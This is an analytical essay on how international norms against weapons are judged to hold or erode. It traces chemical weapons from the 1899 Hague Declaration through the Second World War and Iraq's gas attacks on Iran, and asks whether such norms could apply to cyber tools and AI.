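# Whether norms against specific weapons can hold for software-based, diffuse capabilities

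## What a norm against a weapon is, and how to tell whether it holds

Chemical weapons are toxic chemicals used as weapons, such as chlorine, mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin. Both sides used them on a large scale in the First World War. States promised in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use them in war again, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 also outlawed making and keeping them. Governments have broken these promises more than once, most notoriously Iraq in the 1980s and Syria from 2013. Still, most wars of the past century were fought without gas, including some between states that had large stocks of it.

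Could states do the same for weapons made of code? The question covers hacking tools and cyber operations, as well as engineered microbes, autonomous weapons and advanced AI models, which are only partly software or are part of civilian industry. The answer depends on what a norm against a weapon is and on what counts as its failure, which is hard to define.

### The basic terms

A norm is a shared expectation about what states may and may not do, whether or not it is written into law. The United States refused to accept a ban on gas shells at the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, so no treaty required it to forgo them. Yet a member of the American delegation noticed a tendency "to attach odium" to his country's position. Richard Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, reads the remark as an early sign of a norm against gas. Gas has become the standard case in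 this field, in part because of Price's work.

A taboo is a norm so strong that people consider breaking it shameful whatever the military gain. Nina Tannenwald, who studied the non-use of nuclear weapons, gave three marks of a taboo, which E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists as absoluteness, unthinkingness and taken-for-grantedness. The old rule against poison had all three. According to Price, the Hague delegates adopted it without controversy and almost without discussion.

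A use ban forbids using a weapon but lets states make and store it. The Geneva Protocol was a use ban, and most states weakened it further by reserving the right to disregard it against any power that broke it. A possession ban forbids having the weapon at all. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that keeps mustard gas is in breach even if it never uses it.

Three more terms concern enforcement, and Price's April 2017 article for Good Authority, a political science site, describes an example of each from the Syrian civil war. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a rule. After Syria joined the CWC in 2013, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked that it was dismantling its declared arsenal. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, as a joint investigation by the OPCW and the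 United Nations did in 2016 when it held the Syrian government responsible for at least three chemical attacks and the Islamic State for one. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening retaliation (punishment) or by making the act unlikely to succeed (denial). The United States meant the cruise missiles it fired at Syria in April 2017 as punishment. Gas masks and protective suits are a form of denial.

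### What counts as evidence

A single violation is weak evidence that a norm has failed. Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie argued in 1986, as Price recalled in a 2013 guest post for the blog Duck of Minerva, that an international norm can stay valid while states violate it, and that what matters is how the violators justify themselves and how others respond. Scholars agree on little beyond this. *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) found inconsistent terms and no agreed measure of strength, and Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, still report that assessments vary widely and often conflict. Most assessments use some combination of four signs.

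The most obvious sign of whether a norm holds is how often states use the weapon. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that constant non-compliance eventually destroys a norm because states stop trusting that others feel bound. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think compliance is a poor measure. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying, including those against torture and mercenaries, and found that each had been modified or replaced rather than simply disappearing. Non-use can mislead too, since armies avoid weapons for many reasons. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it, but nobody present knew why he hadn't. Price, who tells the story, adds that avoiding a weapon, whatever the reason, becomes an argument for continuing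 to avoid it.

A second kind of evidence is what violators say about their own conduct. In *Death to Norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, distinguished breaking a rule and denying it from claiming that the rule does not or should not apply. She was reviewing an article by Ryder McKeown on American interrogation policy after the attacks of September 2001. McKeown argued that the Bush administration not only violated the norm against torture but also campaigned, much as activists had campaigned against landmines, to make what he considered torture acceptable for a state again. Carpenter suggested that if open claims do more damage than secret breaches, activists who force a government to state its policy might make matters worse. She was not sure, though, that McKeown had shown that open claims do more damage.

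Another test is how others react when the norm is broken. Governments largely ignored Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, and Price contrasts that with the outcry over Syria in 2013. Outcry has limits, however. In 2017 he wrote that norms "depend on punishment," and he called the Security Council's inaction on the 2016 findings, after Russia used its veto, a serious failure to reinforce the taboo.

Finally, disputes over a norm's validity (should it bind anyone?) tend to weaken it, while disputes over its application (does it cover this case, and what does it require here?) are routine and can strengthen it by clarifying it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann draw this distinction, and *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a comparison of six cases from the slave trade to commercial whaling, supports it. When the United States used tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, for example, it maintained that this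 was not chemical warfare, which disputed how the ban on chemical warfare applied but left the ban itself in place.

But disputes over how a norm applies can do harm. Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, suggest that norms may weaken when states challenge them "at the edges." The gas ban is open to such a challenge because the CWC lets police use some chemicals that soldiers may not. In 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow with an incapacitating gas that killed at least 125 hostages. An E-International Relations article raises the concern that weapons of this type could weaken the ban while its defenders ignore them to keep the rule simple. Panke and Petersohn find that when strong challengers attack a norm in changing circumstances, a precise norm is more likely to die than a vague one, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A ban on a particular kind of software would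 be vulnerable in this way.

### The argument from denial

Price's 2013 post applied these ideas to the sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, which had killed some 1,400 people weeks earlier, by the count he used. Price argued that the episode was strengthening the taboo, though many commentators saw it as a blow. Both sides in the war denied having used gas, which implies that both expected users of gas to lose their standing as legitimate political actors. Governments and publics reacted strongly, in language that stigmatised the weapon. Syria then joined the CWC, and other governments were not lining up to follow its example by using gas. After several more years of attacks, Price still found it striking that nobody had claimed responsibility for any of them, and even the Islamic State denied its own.

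This kind of test makes the norm nearly impossible to refute. If Syria had never used gas, that would have counted as evidence for the taboo, but so does the fact that it used gas and lied about it. Condemnation by other states also confirms the norm, and if they do nothing, one can say that they failed to enforce a norm that still exists. E-International Relations lists what the taboo had supposedly survived by 2016: no military strikes after Ghouta, no agreed process for assigning blame, little prospect of trials, and continued use. Only a government openly boasting that it had used gas would seem to count against the taboo, and hardly any government has a reason to do that.

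Denial is also easy, and a government may have motives for it other than respect for the norm. In September 2013, for example, the Syrian government had reason to deny using chemical weapons because it was facing the threat of American air strikes. A false denial is therefore better evidence that a government thinks its audience accepts the norm than that the government accepts it. Even the audience may be less committed than it sounds. Blair and colleagues argue in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* that some citizens privately support using such weapons and hide it for fear of disapproval.

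Price has a partial reply. From the start, he thought the torture taboo had suffered more than the gas taboo, a comparison that requires some idea of what damage looks like. Price (2019), in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, sets out indicators: the nature of the violations, the reactions of third parties, the match between belief and practice, and the building of institutions. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann likewise say a norm has eroded when breaches are widespread and nobody calls them breaches any more. These criteria answer the charge of emptiness but help little in practice, because by the time breaches pass without comment the norm has been gone for a while. The indicators also come without weights. Price concluded in 2019 that the norm was not eroding overall, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025), which looks at violations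 by Syria, Russia and North Korea, calls the ban "eroding fast."

A fair test has to name its conditions of failure beforehand. Four will do for gas, germs and code alike:

1. **Use.** States that have the weapon, and would gain from using it, leave it alone. The norm is failing if use recurs and new users appear.
2. **The violator's account.** An accused government denies the act or pleads an exception. The norm is failing if governments openly claim a right to the weapon.
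3. **Cost.** Other states investigate, name the culprit and make it pay, even when it is a friend. The norm is failing if well-established breaches go unpunished time after time.
4. **The object of the dispute.** Governments argue about what the rule covers and accept the rule itself. The norm is failing if they reject it, or if exceptions pile up until the forbidden practice carries on under another name.

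Whether states use a weapon, and with what consequences, should count for more than what governments say about it. If denials and speeches are the only evidence for a norm, we know that states profess it, but it may not restrain them.

### Dual-use, diffuse and software-based

Three properties of the newer capabilities are easy to run together, though each does a different kind of damage to a ban.

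A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water but was also used in bombs in Syria. Banning possession of such a substance isn't sensible, so a treaty has to prohibit certain purposes rather than the substance itself, and inspectors have to judge what a stock is for. This makes arms control harder but not impossible. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use.

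A diffuse capability is one that many actors can acquire, copy or build without scarce materials or large facilities. If only five governments can make a weapon, they can agree among themselves not to make or use it, but if any competent group can make it, the ban also needs police, export controls and the help of private firms. A norm among states has little influence on people who are not concerned with a state's reputation. Chemical weapons are already partly diffuse, since chemical agents are much more accessible than nuclear weapons, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute notes.

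Bans on software are harder to verify than bans on physical weapons. Inspectors can enforce a ban on possessing shells or warheads by counting stocks, but counting does not work for software because code is so easy to copy. A state can delete a hacking tool in front of inspectors and keep a copy on another drive. It can also change software after an inspection. An inspector who certifies on Monday that a drone's program requires a human to approve every strike cannot be sure that this will still be true after an update on Tuesday. Code can also stay secret until it is used, and sometimes it has to. Unlike a mustard-gas shell, many cyber weapons can stop working once they are declared, because they exploit a flaw that the defender has not noticed and could then repair.

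A capability can be dual-use, software-based or diffuse without being all three. A uranium enrichment plant is dual-use, but it isn't software and few actors can build one. The guidance program of a long-range missile is software, but it is useless to anyone without the missile. The most advanced AI models are dual-use software, but training one takes so much computing power that few organisations can do it. Such a model becomes diffuse mainly when somebody publishes or steals its trained parameters. Where a capability still depends on a scarce physical ingredient, a ban can restrict that ingredient.

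### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe argue that "dual-use" combines two separate variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy, which affects how much an inspection of it would reveal.

A limit on battleships is easier to verify than a limit on armed drones. A battleship differs from a cargo vessel in size, shape and building material, and disguising it as one takes heavy alterations that make it a worse warship. Because navies and shipping are so widespread, inspectors in a shipyard could learn a good deal that has nothing to do with battleships, but a rival can do most of the checking from a distance. Many military drones look the same as civilian ones, so inspectors would have to enter the factories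 to verify a limit on armed drones. There they would also see how the country builds its other military drones and perhaps the power systems of its best commercial models. A government that was fully complying with the agreement might still refuse to let them in.

Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in a "dead zone" for arms control, made up of technologies that are widely integrated and whose civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish. Nuclear technology's uses are also hard to tell apart, but it falls outside this zone because it is isolated. An inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of the armed forces, and states have accepted intrusive inspections under those conditions.

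In their account, distinguishability has four components: physical characteristics, the path of development, patterns of deployment, and the speed with which a state could convert a civilian asset to military use. Military code is hard to distinguish from civilian code on all four. It has no physical form to photograph, programmers write attack tools on the same machines they use for other software, those tools run on ordinary computers, and converting a civilian program can take no longer than a software update.

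All this matters most for possession bans, which have to be checked in peacetime. A use ban needs less checking. The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors, and a gas attack can be detected without inspecting laboratories. For code, though, enforcing a use ban depends on attribution. If nobody can establish who carried out an attack, nobody can assess the violator's excuses or punish the violator.

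## Poison gas from the Geneva Protocol to 1945

### The Hague Declaration and its failure

States first banned poison gas in the Hague Declaration of 1899, when they agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases." The wording appears in *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), the first volume of a study of chemical and biological warfare by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). None of the states had poison gas at the time, and for that reason Price, in an interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, called the ban "almost a throwaway." He pointed out that people have usually protested against a new weapon after its first use, but in this case they objected before it.

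The Declaration left an obvious gap because it covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas. When war came in 1914, both sides began with irritants. French soldiers fired tear-gas cartridges of a kind the Paris police had used. In October, German guns fired 3,000 irritant shells at Neuve-Chapelle, with so little effect that the French apparently noticed nothing unusual. The British also considered an irritant that they thought was too weak to break the Hague rules, but they rejected it in case the Germans followed their example.

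Germany turned to lethal gas because trench warfare had halted its armies and used up most of its explosives. Shells were also scarce, so Fritz Haber, the chemist in charge, suggested releasing chlorine from cylinders in the front trenches and letting the wind carry it to the enemy lines. Because the Declaration covered only projectiles, this method arguably complied with its wording. In the attacks at Ypres in the spring of 1915, German troops released 498 tons of chlorine and caused many thousands of casualties. The Allies decided within weeks to use gas themselves. Some people still paid attention to the Declaration's exact wording. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* cautiously reports a French official's 1919 claim that France had held back its deadlier shells until Germany violated that wording by firing similar ones.

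Armies used about 3,600 tons of gas in 1915 and 59,000 tons in 1918. SIPRI's rough figures put gas casualties for the whole war at 1.3 million, including at least 91,000 deaths, more than half of them Russian. High explosive caused about ten million casualties. By July 1918, half the ammunition in a typical German divisional dump was gas. The delegates had given up nothing by accepting the 1899 ban, and it gave commanders little reason to hold back once gas looked useful.

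### What the Geneva Protocol did and did not prohibit

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to acquire or possess gas, but the victors found it harder to write a rule for themselves. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan came close to accepting gas as an ordinary weapon. Their experts reported that nobody could supervise research into new gases, and that nobody could restrict the manufacture of gas because several gases had large and growing peacetime uses. The experts thought the only practical limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities and leave armies free to use gas on each other.

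On the day of that report Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State in the American delegation, proposed a complete ban on use, with wording from the Versailles treaty. The conference adopted it. The resulting treaty never came into force, but the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 took up the idea and much of the language. The experts were right that diplomacy at the time could not achieve a ban on manufacture. Root's proposal avoided their objection by prohibiting the use of gas in war and leaving the chemical industry alone. The Canadian delegate, Robert Borden, admitted that such a rule would probably not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare in peacetime.

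The Protocol prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of similar liquids, materials and devices, and it extends the ban to bacteriological warfare. It banned only use, so a party could still make and store all of these. The treaty provided no inspectors, set no penalties and did not say who would decide whether a party had broken it. Almost half a century later, SIPRI's *CBW and the Law of War* (1973) still described the law against producing and possessing chemical weapons as rudimentary. A general ban on possessing them came only with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, according to SIPRI (1997).

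France ratified the Protocol first, in 1926, followed by the Soviet Union and Italy in 1928, Germany in 1929 and Britain in 1930. Japan signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1970. The United States had pressed for the ban but did not ratify it until 1975. Much of the American opposition held that gas was humane, as the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, argued in 1926. British statistics seemed to support this claim, since only 3.3 per cent of the 180,983 soldiers officially listed as gassed had died. The Trench adds that those statistics left out whole categories of victims.

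France, the Soviet Union and Britain were among the states that reserved the right to retaliate. Their reservations turned the Protocol into a promise not to use gas first and gave governments a respectable reason to keep stocks. The treaty set no penalty for violations, so a state could present its stockpile as the means of enforcing it. The Soviet defence commissar, Voroshilov, announced in 1938 that his country still adhered to the ban and was fully prepared to use gas on the soil of any aggressor that broke it.

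### Ethiopia and China

Italy had ratified the Protocol without reservations, and Ethiopia ratified it in 1935, shortly before the first reports of Italian gas attacks. That December Italian aircraft dropped tear-gas grenades and then mustard-gas bombs. The bombs had limited success because soldiers learned to avoid the fragments that marked the poisoned ground. From late January 1936 the aircraft sprayed mustard gas instead, which left no fragments as a warning. Groups of up to eighteen planes covered areas too wide to run from. By March several ambulance units were treating a hundred or more gas cases a day. In early April aircraft reportedly sprayed the town of Korem on four successive days.

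Soviet commentators estimated that gas caused 15,000 of the Ethiopian army's roughly 50,000 casualties, and that Italy shipped in 700 tons of it. SIPRI repeats these numbers without vouching for them. Its own evidence comes mainly from foreign doctors, ambulance crews and journalists, and it considers it beyond reasonable doubt that Italy used gas. It also thinks gas probably shortened the war without changing who won.

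Italy denied the first reports. It later told the League of Nations that the Protocol did not forbid gas as a reprisal for other crimes, and it accused the Ethiopians of torturing prisoners and firing dumdum bullets. This argument was weak because Italy had reserved no right of reprisal, but by disputing how the Protocol applied, Italy conceded that a rule existed. The League had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but it added none for the gas, and it lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won.

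Japan used gas in China over a much longer period. The Chinese government counted 889 incidents before 1939. Most of the well-documented attacks involved irritants. For an attack in July 1938, the Japanese army brought up about 18,000 candles that gave off arsenical smoke, enough for a nine-kilometre front. According to Japanese training pamphlets, the smoke, officially a harassing agent, made some men bleed from the nose and mouth and die. At Ichang in October 1941, Japanese forces used mustard gas and lewisite, another blistering agent, and caused a reported 1,600 casualties, 600 of them fatal. In May 1942, Japanese soldiers are said to have killed about 800 people by releasing gas into tunnels where peasants were hiding.

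The closest thing to an overall figure is another Soviet estimate, which attributes up to ten per cent of Chinese losses in several battles to chemical weapons. After the war, Japanese officers admitted using irritants, which they considered lawful, but denied using anything deadlier. They had a strong motive to deny it because war crimes trials were approaching, and SIPRI thinks the number and variety of the reports make the denial hard to believe.

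China complained to the League in October 1937 and again ten months later, and it wrote to the governments of the major powers. They ignored the reports, according to *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*. By contrast, a year before the first complaint, insurgents in the Spanish Civil War claimed to have gas after government guns had reportedly fired tear-gas shells. Britain sent diplomats to warn of grave consequences if anyone used gas, even in reprisal.

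Ethiopia and China had no significant stocks of gas and almost no protection against it. The Chinese soldiers at Ichang had no masks and fought barefoot or in straw sandals. Neither country had an ally ready to retaliate on its behalf. European governments also did not count either country among the civilised nations, a factor to which Price gives more weight than most writers on deterrence do. American officers said the war in Ethiopia held no lessons for them because it was a colonial war against an unprepared enemy. The norm of the 1930s protected people who could retaliate and, to some extent, people whom the powers regarded as their own kind.

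### Large stocks and little use in Europe

When war broke out in 1939, few people were willing to predict that gas would not be used. Stocks of chemical weapons were modest at first, but by 1945 the two sides had about half a million tons, five times the amount armies had used in the First World War, according to von Hippel (2022), an environmental health scientist who has written a history of chemical weapons and pesticides.

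The European armies used almost none of their poison gas in battle during the Second World War. In September 1939 Polish mustard gas injured German soldiers at a bridge near Jaslo, but a German committee concluded that the Polish high command had not ordered its use. A Soviet account says that in May 1942 German forces pumped gas into quarries near Kerch where soldiers and civilians were sheltering. The galleries contained mass graves with more than 3,000 bodies. The German state also murdered prisoners with gas on an enormous scale in its camps, so its restraint on the battlefield can't have come from a general horror of killing people with gas.

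#### Fear of retaliation

The simplest explanation is deterrence by threat of punishment, and the official papers contain many such threats. Churchill instructed in September 1940 that "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply." The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) started from that instruction. In May 1942 he announced that Britain would treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union as an attack on itself and would carry gas warfare across Germany from the air. Roosevelt similarly promised in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas first but would answer any Axis use with the fullest possible retaliation.

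German chemists working on insecticides discovered the nerve agents tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938. The Allies had neither, and both were far more poisonous than any gas used in the previous war. In May 1943 Hitler discussed gas with his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and Otto Ambros, a chemist from the company that made tabun. Hitler accepted that the Allies might be ahead in the older gases, but he believed that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros convinced him that the Allies also knew about tabun and could make more of it than Germany could.

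Ambros was wrong. Von Hippel suggests that he may have reached his conclusion because American scientific journals had stopped publishing in the relevant field. The censors were in fact suppressing work on the insecticide DDT. If that is right, Allied secrecy helped deter Germany by making it fear a weapon the Allies didn't have.

Fear of retaliation should have weakened as Germany's defeat approached. In the autumn of 1944 Goebbels, Bormann and Robert Ley, among the most extreme party leaders, urged Hitler to use the nerve agents. Speer recalled that Hitler suggested using gas against the Soviet army at a military conference, but dropped the idea when nobody supported it. Speer also claimed to have kept raw materials away from the gas factories, but he first said so while on trial for his life at Nuremberg, which is a reason for caution. Still, the generals' silence fits deterrence well.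 Allied bombers could reach any German city, and officers who expected to survive the war had more to fear than Hitler did.

Deterrence does not easily explain why Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not use gas, a comparison Churchill himself later drew. Both could retaliate against air raids on cities, and before the war people had feared such raids as much as gas. If mutual vulnerability produces restraint, it should have done so in both cases. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) adds that in many wars a state with gas fought an enemy without any and still did not use it.

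#### Military value and preparation

Perhaps gas was not worth using. It depended on wind and temperature, strained supply lines and forced the attacker's own troops to wear masks. Germany had little need for it while its armies were advancing quickly. German experts later concluded that a chemical warhead would add little to the V-2 rocket.

But gas would have been very useful at times, and soldiers on both sides knew it. General Omar Bradley, who commanded American ground forces at the Normandy landings, wrote that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach would have made his troops lose their foothold. The head of the American Chemical Warfare Service, who unlike Bradley was promoting his own branch, thought that heavy gas attacks might have delayed the invasion by six months. SIPRI cites evidence that the British, who were expecting a German landing in 1940, would have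 used gas on the beaches if German troops had established themselves there.

Lack of preparation explains the non-use of gas better in the early years of the war than in the late ones, because there was no shortage of gas by 1944. Churchill complained bitterly about the slow growth of the British stockpile and wanted to know who was to blame. Roosevelt considered gas off limits, which held back funding for it in the United States. Price told BackStory that the Americans therefore felt less well equipped than their enemy, and that the Germans felt the same. A German post-war account likewise gave the legal ban as part of the reason gas had low priority in Germany. The shortage was thus partly an effect of the Protocol, so it is not a fully separate explanation.

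#### The culture of armies

Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, looked for the answer inside the armed services. His book *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) compares three restraints that Britain and Germany had when they entered the war, against sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing civilians and using gas. Only the restraint on gas survived. Legro attributes this to organisational culture, meaning a service's settled beliefs about how to fight. Germany's submarine arm believed in attacking merchant shipping and Britain's bomber force believed in strategic bombing, so each had plans and equipment ready when the restraint came under pressure, whereas neither country's army believed in gas. Legro treats the legal ban as secondary, though, as *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* notes, he does not dismiss it altogether.

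This explains the difference between gas and bombing better than deterrence does. There is also good evidence that officers disliked gas. At Loos in September 1915, the first British gas attack, commanders had to fill their trenches with unreliable equipment and wait for a meteorologist's forecast before setting the time of the attack. Much of the gas blew back and injured some 2,500 of their own men, although it also helped the infantry overrun the German front line.

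Japan does not fit the argument well. Its senior officers were not enthusiastic about gas either, yet the army used it in China for years. The British and American armies in France also overcame their distaste, and by 1918 they wanted gas in 20 to 30 per cent of their future artillery ammunition. Culture seems to affect how far a service prepares for gas and how hard it pushes for permission to use it, but even an unenthusiastic army may use gas against an enemy that has no masks and no gas of its own.

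#### Stigma

Price's explanation starts from the weapon's reputation. His method, which he calls genealogy after Nietzsche, traces how a moral attitude grew out of accidents and struggles for power, without assuming that its present purpose explains its origin. For gas, he begins with the ban of 1899. Because of that ban, people could condemn gas itself when it arrived in 1915, whereas they condemned other weapons mainly for particular uses, such as attacks on civilians.

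The advocates of gas then damaged their own cause. After the war the American Chemical Warfare Service circulated frightening accounts of its products, and the *New York Times* reported in 1921 that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. When the Senate was considering the Protocol in 1926, members of the same service assured the public that gas was not so terrible, but by then people believed the earlier accounts. Few civilians had experienced gas, so they could not get used to it as they later did to bombing, and Price thinks this kept them afraid of it.

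An article in The Conversation dates the special condemnation of gas later, to when the world saw its effects in the First World War. Soldiers' testimony only partly supports this. The Trench describes gas in 1918 as one nuisance among many for men who also lived with rats, snipers and shelling. Price observes that tanks, rather than gas, embody the horror of the war in *All Quiet on the Western Front*. The fighting probably supplied much of the public's fear, and the earlier ban gave that fear a legal form. Only records of actual decisions can show whether the resulting stigma restrained anyone between 1939 and 1945.

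### Churchill's minute of July 1944

In June 1944 Germany began attacking London with V-1 flying bombs. Planners in London considered gas attacks on the launching sites but rejected them because the Allied air forces were busy supporting the invasion of France. Eisenhower, the supreme commander, firmly opposed the idea. On 6 July Churchill sent a minute on gas to General Ismay, his chief staff officer. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* describes him as pressing for plans to drench a hundred German cities with gas.

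Churchill dismissed the moral question in the minute. He wrote that everybody had used gas in the last war and the Church had not complained, while the bombing of open cities, which people then regarded as forbidden, was now something everybody did. He compared the change to changing fashions in the length of women's skirts. If the bombardment of London became serious, he might ask his staff to support gas attacks on the cities of the Ruhr and elsewhere in Germany that would leave most of the people there needing constant medical attention. He wanted "sensible people" to study the matter "in cold blood," and not the "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists" he kept running into.

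*Churchill and Gas Warfare (2013)* quotes Churchill's claim that the Germans had held back from using gas on Britain only because "they fear the retaliation." He inferred that whatever the Germans feared must be to Britain's advantage. He thought deterrence restrained Germany but not Britain, whose superiority in the air gave it reason to consider starting a gas war.

On 26 July the Chiefs of Staff advised, on purely military grounds, that starting chemical warfare would do more harm than good. Their planners had examined germ warfare as well as gas, according to a press report in the archive Papers Past. Churchill wrote three days later that he was "not at all convinced," but he gave way.

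The exchange is hard to reconcile with a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, which people follow without thinking. The V-1 carried ordinary explosive, so Britain would have been the first to use gas, which it had promised not to do and which its reservation did not permit. The prime minister treated that promise as a matter of fashion. His staff studied the proposal for nearly three weeks and did not cite the promise as an objection.

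The minute does, however, show that Churchill had to treat gas differently from high explosive. His air force was already bombing German cities with high explosive, and he needed no special study or plea for support to continue. He expected his own officers to resist the use of gas, and the insult he chose suggests that he expected them to object on moral grounds. Because of the norm, he had to make a case for using gas, and that case then failed for other reasons.

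Those reasons don't clearly separate deterrence from military value, because a military assessment of a gas war has to include the enemy's reply. Public opinion was no clearer. A wartime morale report in the MOI Digital archive found that most people apparently opposed reprisals with gas or flying bombs, "if only because" these might divert aircraft from military targets. It added that nobody would mind even heavier bombing of German cities.

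### The United States and Japan

Japan's conduct is strong evidence for deterrence. Its army used gas in China but not in battle against the Americans. When the Army General Staff asked to begin chemical warfare during the Marianas campaign of 1944, which it considered decisive, the prime minister, General Tojo, refused. In June 1942 Roosevelt had also threatened to retaliate if Japan went on using gas against China. A post-war American survey nevertheless lists reported incidents in China up to May 1945, so a threat on behalf of an ally seems to have been less effective than one on a country's own behalf.

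American restraint is much harder to explain in this way. Japan could have used gas against troops in the field or against the Chinese, but it could not reach American cities. It had made only a few thousand tons of the main agents and had done almost nothing to protect its own civilians. Neither country had ratified the Protocol, so no treaty prohibited the United States from using gas against Japan. The military case for using gas was also stronger than in Europe. Japanese soldiers on the Pacific islands fought from caves and tunnels that shells could not clear, and Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the Chemical Warfare Service called gas the most promising weapon against them.

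According to one account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a plan to shell Iwo Jima with gas before the landing, and Roosevelt rejected it. SIPRI warns that others have strongly questioned this account. It is more certain that General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, kept raising the possibility of gas with his colleagues after the heavy losses on Iwo Jima and Okinawa. The Chemical Warfare Service tested gas against mock Japanese caves in Utah, but the tests did not impress the War Department. The Service also calculated that bombers using gas could cause five to ten million Japanese casualties.

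Deterrence does not fully explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan. The rest of the explanation is partly senior officers' doubts about gas, as Legro would expect, and partly Roosevelt's firm personal opposition. But a strong norm should not depend so heavily on one man. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Truman did not seem to share his antipathy. Racist propaganda had meanwhile made gassing Japanese soldiers more acceptable to much of the American public. Military and political leaders were becoming less reluctant to consider gas as a final, decisive act when the atomic bomb became available. Price himself asks whether the United States would have used gas if the island campaign had lasted another year or two.

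## Poison gas in the Iran–Iraq War

Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen during the 1960s, and other governments did little in response. Egyptian scientists later helped Iraq make rapid progress with its own programme, according to the Wilson Center's *Part II*, one of three linked articles on Iraqi records of the war with Iran.

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and expected to win within days. By mid-1982 it was on the defensive against massed infantry attacks, and it turned to gas to offset Iran's advantage in numbers. Iran had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1929 and Iraq since 1931, as SIPRI (1984) noted, so the ban on use applied to both, but Iraq violated it for at least five years. According to the Wilson Center's *Part I*, Iraq later declared to UN inspectors that between 1983 and 1988 it had used 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 140 tons of tabun and 600 tons of sarin, in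 about 100,000 bombs, shells and rockets. The total is more than three times the tonnage that Soviet commentators attributed to Italy in Ethiopia.

### From mustard gas to nerve agents

Iran dates the first Iraqi gas attack to January 1981, and one of the first independent news reports appeared in August 1982, according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*. Large-scale use began in 1983, and Iran first complained to the United Nations that November. In February 1984, expecting a major offensive, the Iraqi military publicly warned that there was an insecticide for every harmful insect and that Iraq had it.

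In March 1984, the UN Secretary-General sent four specialists from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland to Iran. Iraq opposed the visit and would not admit them to its territory. Near the front, they examined bombs with steel casings only one or two millimetres thick, too thin for ordinary explosive bombs but well suited to scattering a liquid. Iranian volunteers removed the fuse from an unexploded bomb so the team could sample the liquid inside. The United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984) records that laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified it as mustard gas.

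The day before the team left, Iranian officials asked it to examine a second liquid, from an attack reported the previous day. The liquid was tabun, a nerve agent. The evidence was weaker than for the mustard gas, because an Iranian guardsman had collected the liquid and there was no time to fetch the bomb. But later missions also reported nerve agents, and Iraq eventually declared its tabun. Germany had tabun during the Second World War but never used it in battle, whereas Iraq used it within about a year of starting large-scale gas attacks.

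The Secretary-General had asked the specialists whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran, and if so, which ones and how extensively. He had not asked them who was responsible. Nobody could seriously doubt that it was Iraq, but the omission made it easier for the Security Council to avoid naming it.

### The Security Council's wording

Iran wanted a resolution condemning Iraq. The American delegate had instructions to seek a vote of "no decision" on Iran's draft and to abstain if that failed, according to declassified documents in *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003). British and French diplomats also asked for restraint. On 29 March 1984 Nizar Hamdoon, who headed Iraq's diplomatic office in Washington, told a State Department official that Iraq would prefer a statement by the Council's president to a resolution. He wanted the statement to mention earlier resolutions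 and progress towards ending the war, without naming any country as the user of gas.

The next day the UN Security Council, in its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1984), strongly condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not say who had used them. According to a State Department memo, the text contained "all three elements Hamdoon wanted."

In April 1985 a UN doctor examined Iranian patients in hospitals in Belgium, West Germany and Britain, and concluded that mustard gas had injured them. At its *2576th Meeting* (1985) the Security Council declared itself "appalled" by the use of chemical weapons against Iranian soldiers, but did not name the attacker. Iraq replied that it would use all available means if Iran attacked its territory again. The reply appears in the *Letter dated 30 July 2002* from Iran's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, a partisan account that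 quotes the UN documents at length.

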